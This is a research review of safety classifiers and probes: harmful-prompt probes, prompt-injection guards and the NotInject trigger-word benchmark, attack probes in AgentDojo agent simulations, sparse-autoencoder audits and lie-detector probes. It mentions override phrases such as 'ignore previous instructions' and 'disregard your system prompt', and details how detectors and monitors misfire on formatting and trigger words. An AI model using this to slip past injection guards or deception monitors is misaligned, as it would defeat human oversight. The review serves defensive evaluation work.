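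When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether each prompt was harmful, the models labelled at least 96.5% of every collection correctly. This doesn't prove that the activations the probes used contained the answer, because the researchers recorded those activations without asking the model for a verdict.

### Questions against commands

The misleading cue may have been whether a prompt was a question or a command. ForbiddenQuestions, judging by its name, consists of questions, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* describes BeaverTails as question-and-answer pairs, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands. A probe could therefore separate the training classes fairly well by labeling questions as harmful, much as a detector trained on GenImage could label JPEGs as real.

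The test collections seem to reverse this. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) includes sample prompts from several of them. The AdvBench sample is a command beginning "Suggest methods for", while the Dolly sample asks about the difference between hardwood and softwood. A probe that relied on sentence form would miss harmful commands and flag harmless questions, which is roughly what happened.

This is an inference from the collections' names and a few examples. Wang and colleagues blame superficial patterns in general and don't report how many questions each collection contains. Sentence form can't explain everything either, because other probes separated Alpaca from AdvBench almost perfectly, and both consist mostly of commands.

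A direct test would turn Alpaca's commands into questions and score both versions. As with the photographs in the JPEG test, any rise in these harmless prompts' scores would have to come from the change.

### How far word counts go

Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short word sequences. With equally large classes, the score of a prompt is

Σ log [ P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless) ], summed over its words w,

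and a positive score means "harmful". Suppose that one word in a prompt is 20 times as common in harmful training prompts, and another is 5 times as common in harmless ones. They contribute log 20 ≈ 3.0 and −log 5 ≈ −1.6, so together they push the score up by 1.4.

These classifiers reached 84–100% accuracy on held-out prompts from the training collections, and most exceeded 95%. Because the held-out test is this easy, a probe's 98% is weak evidence that it recognises harm. But the comparison doesn't show that the probes use the same words as these classifiers, and some words are reasonable evidence of harm.

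### Harmless prompts in the form of harmful ones

In the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while preserving the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then scored these rewrites with probes trained on the original harmful prompts.

The paper reports 8–37% "accuracy" on the rewrites but uses the term inconsistently. The researchers first predict that a probe that detected harm would score much lower on the rewrites, which would make accuracy the share flagged as harmful. They later attribute the low scores to probes misclassifying harmless text as harmful, which makes accuracy the share labelled harmless. Only the second meaning fits the rest of the results, and it implies that the probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewrites.

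In a second step, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, changing their sentence structure but keeping their meaning. The table shows the share that probes trained with Alpaca labelled harmless:

| Model | Source of the prompts | Dangerous words replaced | Then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 20.6% | 96.0% |
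| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The first step changes the true label while keeping the wording as similar as possible. The second step is a matched-pair test for text, since the prompts are harmless both before and after it. Together they are good evidence that the probes depended heavily on something other than harm.

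It is harder to say what the probes were reacting to, because rewriting a sentence rarely changes only one property. The instructions for the first step asked for replacements that sounded like the original words, and one example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so some probes may have been reacting to odd text. The paraphrases could also have looked harmless because of their style, since GPT-4o wrote them and another OpenAI model had generated Alpaca's instructions. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have been a useful control, because a probe that recognises harm should still flag them.

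### Trigger words in harmless sentences

XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts, and concluded that the probes also relied on trigger words.

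That conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the probes flagged the rewrites at least as often, even though GPT-4o had removed the dangerous words from them. The sentence form of the XSTest prompts may therefore have triggered the probes. Comparing "How to kill a Python process" with "How to stop a Python process" would help separate the two explanations.

Older toxicity classifiers, which score comments for abuse, show reliance on single words more clearly. In 2018, Dixon, Li and colleagues put different identity terms into the same template sentences and found that harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" could receive high toxicity scores. Abusive comments in the training data mentioned such terms unusually often. The researchers reduced the bias by adding harmless text that contained the terms, and developers of prompt-injection classifiers later tried a similar remedy.

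### The word "ignore"

Many prompt injections tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that ProtectAIv2, then a leading open text guard for prompt injection, flagged a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. They plotted its attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each token, and found very high values on "ignore". Like a heatmap, the plot suggested that the word was a cue but didn't prove that the verdict depended on it.

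To test the idea, they built NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a harmless collection and in a collection of attacks, then calculated

Δr(w) = rank among harmless prompts − rank among attacks.

A word that ranks 3,000th in the first and 40th in the second has a difference of 2,960, which makes it a likely trigger word. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 sentences, and people checked that they were harmless. A third of the sentences had one trigger word, a third had two and a third had three.

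The table shows how guards did on NotInject, on ordinary harmless prompts and on attacks. The last row is Li and Liu's own guard.

| Guard | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
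| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAIv2 flagged NotInject's sentences three times as often as ordinary harmless prompts, which suggests that it reacts to the trigger words. This is stronger evidence than the higher error rates of PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops, which also flagged about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless prompts. But the ProtectAIv2 comparison still uses different sentences. A proper matched-pair test would have replaced only the trigger word in each sentence.

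### A repair that did not reach real prompts

Li and Liu searched for biased words in their own guard by running it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged indicated a bias. This search can find biased words that nobody suspected, but it can't find cues that involve several words, such as sentence form.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the guard from scratch with these sentences included. The share of NotInject's sentences it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing guard on the new sentences helped much less, and false alarms stayed at 31.9%. A general method for discouraging shortcuts reduced false alarms to 13.3%, but the guard then caught only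 65.5% of attacks.

The repair sentences came from the same language model as NotInject's, so the guard may partly have learned what such sentences look like. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a similar remedy on two kinds of harmless prompt. One consisted of 600 sentences written for the benchmark. The other consisted of 872 prompts about security, system prompts and related topics from public collections. They trained two detectors with and without 419 additional harmless sentences that used security language. These are the shares flagged, averaged over five training runs:

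| Detector | Written sentences, before | Written sentences, after | Public prompts, before | Public prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The remedy almost eliminated false alarms on the written sentences but made little difference on the public prompts. Varying the number of added sentences between 100 and 419 had no clear effect. The researchers did not try adding public prompts to the training data, which would be the obvious next step. Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem, because DeBERTa gave scores above 0.9 to about a third of all the harmless test prompts.

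Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, trained guards on harmless sentences that contained NotInject's trigger words. These guards flagged at most 2.1% of similar sentences but 21% of the sentences in NotInject. Some of the paper's other figures are doubtful. In five of six subject areas, it lists InjecGuard as wrong on nearly every attack and nearly every harmless sentence, which looks like a mix-up of labels.

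Shire and Kim also trained a linear classifier, whose weights they could read directly, on word counts. Very common words such as "and" and "you" had the highest weights for "attack", but "disregard", "directives" and "hidden" were also among the highest. The classifier gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Sentence form also mattered, at least for DeBERTa, which flagged 59% of the public prompts with an explicit instruction structure, such as assigning the model a role, and 25% of the rest.

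### Guards in 2025 and 2026

NotInject is no longer difficult for many guards built on larger language models. According to *CourtGuard* (2025), detectors made by prompting Llama or Phi models correctly labelled more than 90% of NotInject's sentences, and the best reached 99.1%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested general safety guards and found that false alarms rose with the number of trigger words but mostly stayed low. With three trigger words, WildGuard flagged 2.7% of the sentences, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and Granite 10.6%. There are only 113 sentences for each trigger-word count, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four mistakes.

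A general safety guard can also pass this test because it rarely flags prompt injections at all. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing in NotInject but caught only 28% of attacks. On Shire and Kim's full set of 1,472 harmless prompts, PromptGuard 2 flagged 15%, but it caught only 37% of the attacks in the main test. A smaller Llama Guard 3 flagged 18% of the harmless prompts and caught only 42% of the attacks. Two guards built specifically for prompt injection caught more attacks but also flagged more harmless prompts. ProtectAIv2 caught 86% of the attacks and flagged 22% of the harmless prompts, while DeBERTa-PI caught 94% and flagged 80%.

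### The same conversation with and without an injection

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran a cleaner matched comparison in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They used AgentDojo, a simulation in which AI agents handle tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel booking while attackers plant instructions in the data. They paired each attacked conversation with the same moment in a run of the same task without an attack. In most pairs, these "clean twins" differed from the attacked version only in the injected text. They also made look-alikes by replacing the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting.

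In standard training data for such probes, the harmless examples come from other moments in attacked conversations, so they also differ from the attacked examples in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. A simple classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96–0.98 in the usual test, close to the probes' 0.97–1.00.

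The researchers then added clean twins, look-alikes and other attack-free moments to the training data. They also added attacks without the usual formatting, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The table gives the median share of harmless cases flagged for six models at a threshold of 0.5, with new tasks in familiar applications:

| Harmless test case | Standard probe | Logistic regression, standard data | Logistic regression, matched data |
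|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Ordinary instruction to a person | 90% | 81% | 33% |

The two logistic regression probes differ only in their training data, so the new data caused most of the improvement. None of the probes was trained on the ordinary instructions in the last row, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, so the gain there is encouraging.

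A stricter threshold hides much of the problem. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of normal text from the training applications, the standard probe flagged only 22% of look-alikes and the matched-data probe flagged 2%. The matched-data probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 79%, but logistic regression caught 91% using only the standard data.

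The repair only partly transferred. In applications absent from training, the matched-data probe flagged just 6% of clean twins, but the share of attacks it caught depended on the model and the threshold. Even in familiar applications, it flagged 49% of harmless notices in two formats that had appeared in its training data only as attacks, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on standard data. As in Shire and Kim's experiment, the added examples helped most with test cases that resembled them.

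### Evidence that probes can do better

*Safety Beyond the Interface* reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% for small probes on three collections of prompts. But each probe was tested on the same collection it was trained on, and Wang and colleagues' probes also did very well under those conditions. Google DeepMind has reported probes for harmful intent that transferred well to new data, though some probes for lying have responded to the topic of a conversation rather than to lying.

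In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes for different harmful topics, each on ten harmful prompts and ten prompts from Alpaca. Average accuracy was 90% on held-out data and 65% on new collections. They also listed the highest-scoring words for some topics. For weapons, "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield" all scored higher than "terrorism". A heatmap over words can therefore be hard to interpret, even though each word, unlike a pixel, means something on its own.

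More varied training data helps considerably. Fomin combined 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, then repeatedly trained a probe on all but one and tested it on the one left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench prompts and 43% of HarmBench prompts, while flagging only 0.4% of Dolly prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model had caught at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. Part of the gain may come from similar harmful collections that remained in the training data.

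Fomin still found that ROC-AUC fell from 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections to 0.912 when the test collection was new. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so anything that identified one of these collections also revealed the label. A classifier could identify a prompt's collection from the activations with 89% accuracy.

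Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the collections did not close the gap. It lowered average accuracy on new collections by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The features that identify a collection therefore seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, which makes this kind of shortcut hard to remove after the data has been collected.

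David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved transfer by following each prompt with a request to classify it and giving the probe the activations from the end of that request. Asking whether the prompt was malicious or benign raised average ROC-AUC on new collections by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B, with little gain for Qwen3.5 9B. Asking for the label A or B, without saying what the letters meant, raised Llama's average by almost as much, 3.6 points.

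David and Fomin argue that trigger words can't explain the gain, because the A/B request contains none. But the user's prompt may still contain trigger words that the probe uses. The gain probably doesn't depend on the model giving its own verdict on harm, since the A/B request never mentions harm. David and Fomin claim only that their probe's scores transfer better, not that it recognises harmfulness.

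## Sparse autoencoders used to inspect safety classifiers

Most of the tests on harmful-prompt and injection classifiers began with a guess about the cue, such as the word "ignore". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest possible cues instead. If a classifier works on SAE features, a person can list the features with the largest weights and read the prompts that activate them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found an unintended cue this way in a classifier for prompts about biological weapons. Later results show that SAEs still help people notice odd cues in training data, but that simpler methods can often find the same cues and that classifiers built on SAE features are usually no more accurate than ordinary probes.

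### Reading a classifier's features

Researchers train an SAE on a language model's activations without any labels for harm. The SAE approximates each activation vector x as a sum of fixed directions:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. In the original design, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

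Two features that point along the axes can reproduce the vector (3, 4) with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) can reproduce it with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours directions that occur often in the model's activations, and researchers hope that these correspond to concepts. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the most active features, for example the top 64.

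A classifier then learns one weight per feature, and its score is a constant plus the sum of each weight times the feature's activation. Suppose the constant is −2 and three features have weights:

| Feature, named from the prompts that activate it | Weight |
|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogen | +3 |
| Request for laboratory instructions | +2 |
| Mention of a deadline | −4 |

A prompt that activates the first two features at strength 1 gets a score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of harm. If the same prompt also mentions a deadline, the score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. A reader can see from the table that the third weight is suspicious. An ordinary probe also has weights, but each applies to a single raw activation, which is hard to interpret. Researchers call such a probe dense because it uses all the activations.

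### A formatting feature in a bioweapons classifier

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of classifier on harmful and harmless prompts related to biological weapons. The researchers trained both on synthetic prompts, using a small language model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million features. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

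The researchers looked at the prompts that activated the classifier's most important features. One feature with a large negative weight, which pushed prompts towards "harmless", responded to instructions for formatting academic writing. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. The classifier had learned a real pattern, but it came from how the synthetic prompts were written.

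Setting the feature to zero and retraining the classifier lowered its performance on most of the synthetic datasets but made no difference on prompts written by people. The drop would be expected if the synthetic test prompts shared the quirk of the training prompts, so it is not necessarily a reason to keep the feature.

A matched-pair test confirmed that the cue affected the verdict. When the researchers added formatting text to harmful prompts, almost all of the scores moved to "harmless", although the requests were just as harmful. The dense classifier made the same mistake, so it had learned the shortcut too, and nobody could have seen this in its weights. Adding phrases that the researchers chose by inspecting raw activations had much less effect, so the classifiers were not simply reacting to extra text.

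The feature classifier did better on prompts translated into other languages or rewritten in encodings such as base64, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for the dense classifier. The dense classifier did slightly better on human-written prompts. Small decision trees built on features were the easiest classifiers to read, but they were less accurate than the weighted sums.

A classifier trained only on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, did about as well as one trained on the features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty makes each feature's activation slightly too small, which leaves a faint copy of every feature in the residual. In the two-entry example above with λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the best activation from 5 to 4.95. If their explanation is wrong, the residual could contain cues that no feature represents, and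 a person who read only the features would miss them.

### Removing features by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed SHIFT, a method for removing a shortcut from a classifier when no labelled data separates the shortcut from the intended cue. They demonstrated it on a classifier of short professional biographies, built on the small language model Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

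SHIFT first estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's performance:

effect of a feature = m(x, with the feature set to 0) − m(x),

where m is the classifier's loss on biography x. Running this ablation separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated it from gradients. It left 67 features. A person read texts that activated each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the job, for example because they concerned language associated with women. The researchers then set those 55 to zero.

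The table gives results on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relation.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matched gender | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
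| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The person's judgements were good. When the researchers instead used the gender labels to pick the 55 most gender-related features automatically, overall accuracy was the same, 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%.

But the task may have been too easy, because words like "she" and "Mr" reveal gender directly. In a later replication, removing only ten features at the model's input, where little information beyond individual words is available, gave 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training text, without using an SAE, gave 86.5% with a probe on the layer SHIFT used and 93.7% with a probe on an earlier layer. So the experiment shows that a person can find and remove a shortcut by reading features, but not that the features need to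 represent anything more abstract than words. A cue such as academic tone would be a harder test, since no short list of words defines it.

Marks, the first author, later agreed that the deletion result weakens confidence that SHIFT will work on harder problems. Marks still thinks the basic argument for the method is sound, because few other methods can remove a known shortcut without data that isolates it. Another participant in the same online discussion doubted that this situation would arise often, since a developer who can afford interpretability research can usually afford to collect better data. That seems right for harmful prompts, at least when the cue is formatting, which a developer can easily vary.

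### Harmful intent and a question-mark feature

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that classifiers with only a few readable features were easier to mislead, even though having fewer features might leave less room to learn accidental patterns. They trained probes for harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca.

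The test was demanding because some harmful prompts included jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply), and some harmless prompts contained a harmful request without asking the model to act on it. For instance, a prompt might ask how many words the request had. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and harmless framings absent from training.

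The dense probe had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training set and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When the researchers trained a probe on its reconstructions instead of the original activations, ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.003 on familiar test data but by 0.04–0.05 on the new data. The concept of harmful intent may also not break down into a few features.

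The features did help the researchers find problems in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A probe trained on that data could have learned to treat questions as harmless, the reverse of the pattern suspected in the probes by Wang and colleagues. The feature analysis also revealed other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the main comparison.

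The dense probe learned from data that the SAE had helped to clean, so the comparison is less one-sided than it appears from the scores. The cleaning may also partly explain why this probe transferred so much better than those by Wang and colleagues, although the harder training examples probably helped too. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with dense probes alone. They also point out that the SAE need not belong to the model being monitored. The fault is in the data, so a developer could look for it with an SAE for a small open model before training a probe on a larger one.

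The team decided to give basic research on SAEs lower priority, citing this result and several others. Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts isn't necessarily more reliable. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person use their understanding of the features to rule some out, as SHIFT does.

### Finding the same cues without an SAE

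*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. SAE probes beat the best of five standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. They also did no better on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues offer an explanation for Anthropic's more favourable result. Bricken and colleagues used the highest value over the whole prompt for each feature, and for each raw activation in the dense classifier. This makes sense for features, but a single raw activation has no particular meaning, so its maximum is a poor summary. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the maximum feature values for SAE probes on 60 of the datasets, the SAE probes beat dense probes on the last token 19.6% of the time. The rate fell to 8.7% when the dense probes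 could also learn which tokens to attend to.

The same paper shows that an SAE isn't always necessary for finding a shortcut. On one dataset, a probe has to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A single SAE feature reached a ROC-AUC of 0.82 on this task but seemed to respond mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This difference in how the texts were prepared is much like the one between GenImage's JPEGs and PNGs.

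The researchers then looked for the cue with an ordinary dense probe. They ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the highest-scoring tokens were also punctuation marks. This check takes little compute and could be tried on any probe. But it shows only what the probe as a whole responds to most strongly, so one dominant cue could hide the rest, whereas an SAE can list several cues separately.

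Feature names need checking as well. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. Another feature detected places in Italy very well, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone auditing a classifier from the descriptions alone would have called this second feature a shortcut and removed it.

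In one case the SAE did have an advantage. One of its features responded to ungrammatical sentences and conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. Many of those labels were wrong. Logistic regression on the raw activations also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate when the researchers tested both on sentences where a vote of three language models had overturned the original label.

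### Language models as judges of features

A person could read the 67 features in the biography classifier, but SAEs with thousands or millions of features need some automation. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to sort the features of reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. Reward models learn from data similar to that used for safety classifiers, though they aren't safety classifiers in the usual sense. The data in this case was about 102,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

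For each of 16,384 features, they added up its activations over all the preferred answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and stops rare features from getting extreme scores. With h⁺ = 90, h⁻ = 30 and C = 40, s is 60/160, or about 0.38. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative scores were to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that got a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2.

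The researchers used the selected features to clean the data. They removed the 4% of answer pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety, then retrained the models. Safety scores on a standard benchmark rose from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one. Removing the same amount at random changed the scores by less than 1 point.

Shi and colleagues use the ratings to filter out features that separate good answers from bad but have nothing to do with safety. These are the most interesting features for finding shortcuts, because a reward model might have learned them by mistake. A filter like this would probably have discarded Anthropic's formatting feature. An auditor looking for shortcuts could use the same ratings to start with features that have a large s and a low relevance rating.

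The paper's most prominent example also casts doubt on the descriptions. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, but its score of +0.59 means it was much more active in the preferred answers, which should be the safer ones. The feature may respond to any discussion of harmful content, including refusals.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked a language model to look for shortcuts in a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. To make this as likely as possible, the researchers used 1,152 training images, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain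 and half showing neither.

For each of the 120 SAE features that best separated the two classes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored how spurious it was on a scale from 0 to 10. Claude had no labels for drains. One version of the prompt asked specifically about tubes and drains, while another asked about any cue that wasn't itself evidence of the disease. With the second version, Claude gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. These included features for drains, electrode leads, text printed on the image and the borders of the picture, none of which the prompt had to name.

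The researchers used the flagged features to sort X-rays into those that seemed to show the cue and those that didn't. The average difference in activations between the two groups gave a direction v. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty on relying on that direction, in one version the average of

[(slope of the score along v) × (component of the activations along v)]².

For example, a slope of 0.5 and a component of 4 give a penalty of 4. The penalty is zero if the score doesn't change along v, even when the activations still show whether a drain is present. Penalising up to eight related directions together gave the best results.

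Before the repair, accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of the four groups defined by disease and drain. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, and several repaired versions matched or exceeded that. This improvement is good evidence that Claude had picked out features the classifier depended on. The apparent advantage over balanced training is less certain because each group had only 25 test patients, which gives a figure of 56% a standard error of about 10 points.

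The procedure also relied partly on human labels. The researchers had used drain labels to balance the 600 X-rays that Claude's features sorted, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients with and without drains. In a hospital's own data, patients with an untreated collapsed lung might be too rare for the procedure to work as well.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that an auditor who relies on the examples that activate a direction most could dismiss a direction that affects a model's behavior. Strengthening one direction made a language model more sycophantic. But when Claude Sonnet 5 described the tokens in the training data that activated this direction most, its descriptions were mostly about formatting and the ends of passages, and its descriptions of random directions were similar.

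### Whether single neurons are readable enough

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

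*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread this evidence and that most neurons are understandable without an SAE. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, while Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

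More systematic studies partly support the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in selected parts of one model raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%.

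*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same allowance for extra loss. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person would therefore still have to examine a great many neurons to follow everything a large model does with one token.

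These results don't flatly contradict Marks and colleagues. Their experiment used a very small model and counted any raw activation as a neuron, while the recent claims concern only the hidden units of MLP layers, which process each token separately.

Anthropic published two studies of neurons in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. John doesn't appear in an automatic description of what activates the neuron, so the usual way of naming features would have missed what it does.

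Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by reading about them, without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. Neurons could still help check a trained classifier, because a detector chosen without labelled data can't have learned that data's quirks. Prompts on which the two disagree would be a good place to start looking for shortcuts the classifier has learned.

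## Lie detectors for language models and what they respond to

One common definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A probe for lies therefore needs training examples labelled by what a language model believes, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers instead put a model in situations where they expect it to lie and label its replies accordingly. These situations also differ from honest ones in other ways, such as the instructions the model received. In 2026, several groups showed that lie probes often respond to those differences. Others got strong results by enlarging the training set or training a separate probe for each kind of deception.

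### Training on honest and dishonest examples

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential method in 2025 that uses every training statement twice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the details. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply both times and record the activations for each token. They leave out the last five tokens, so the statement usually breaks off before it becomes true or false. A logistic regression then learns to predict from these activations which instruction the model received.

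A probe trained this way might learn to detect an intention to deceive, but it might instead learn to detect the word "deceptive" in the prompt, or that the model is playing a dishonest character. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They concluded that the probes detect intent rather than content, but probes that detect only the instruction would give the same result. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, applied similar probes to replies that gave no answer, and so could not be lies, and found that the probes could still distinguish the two instructions.

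Other training sets tie the label to things besides lying. Sets of plain true and false statements label falsehood, whether or not anyone is lying. Stories about characters with a reason to lie also tie the label to role-play and to topics such as excuses. The DolusChat dataset pairs a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, so the prompt can't reveal the label. But the truthful reply always repeats information from the prompt and the dishonest one contradicts it, so a probe could learn to check for agreement with the prompt.

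### Personas that deny established facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on role-play to find out which properties they respond to. The researchers wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in persona, which gave 8,916 answers. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered wrongly, and counted the persona's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model ordinarily says.

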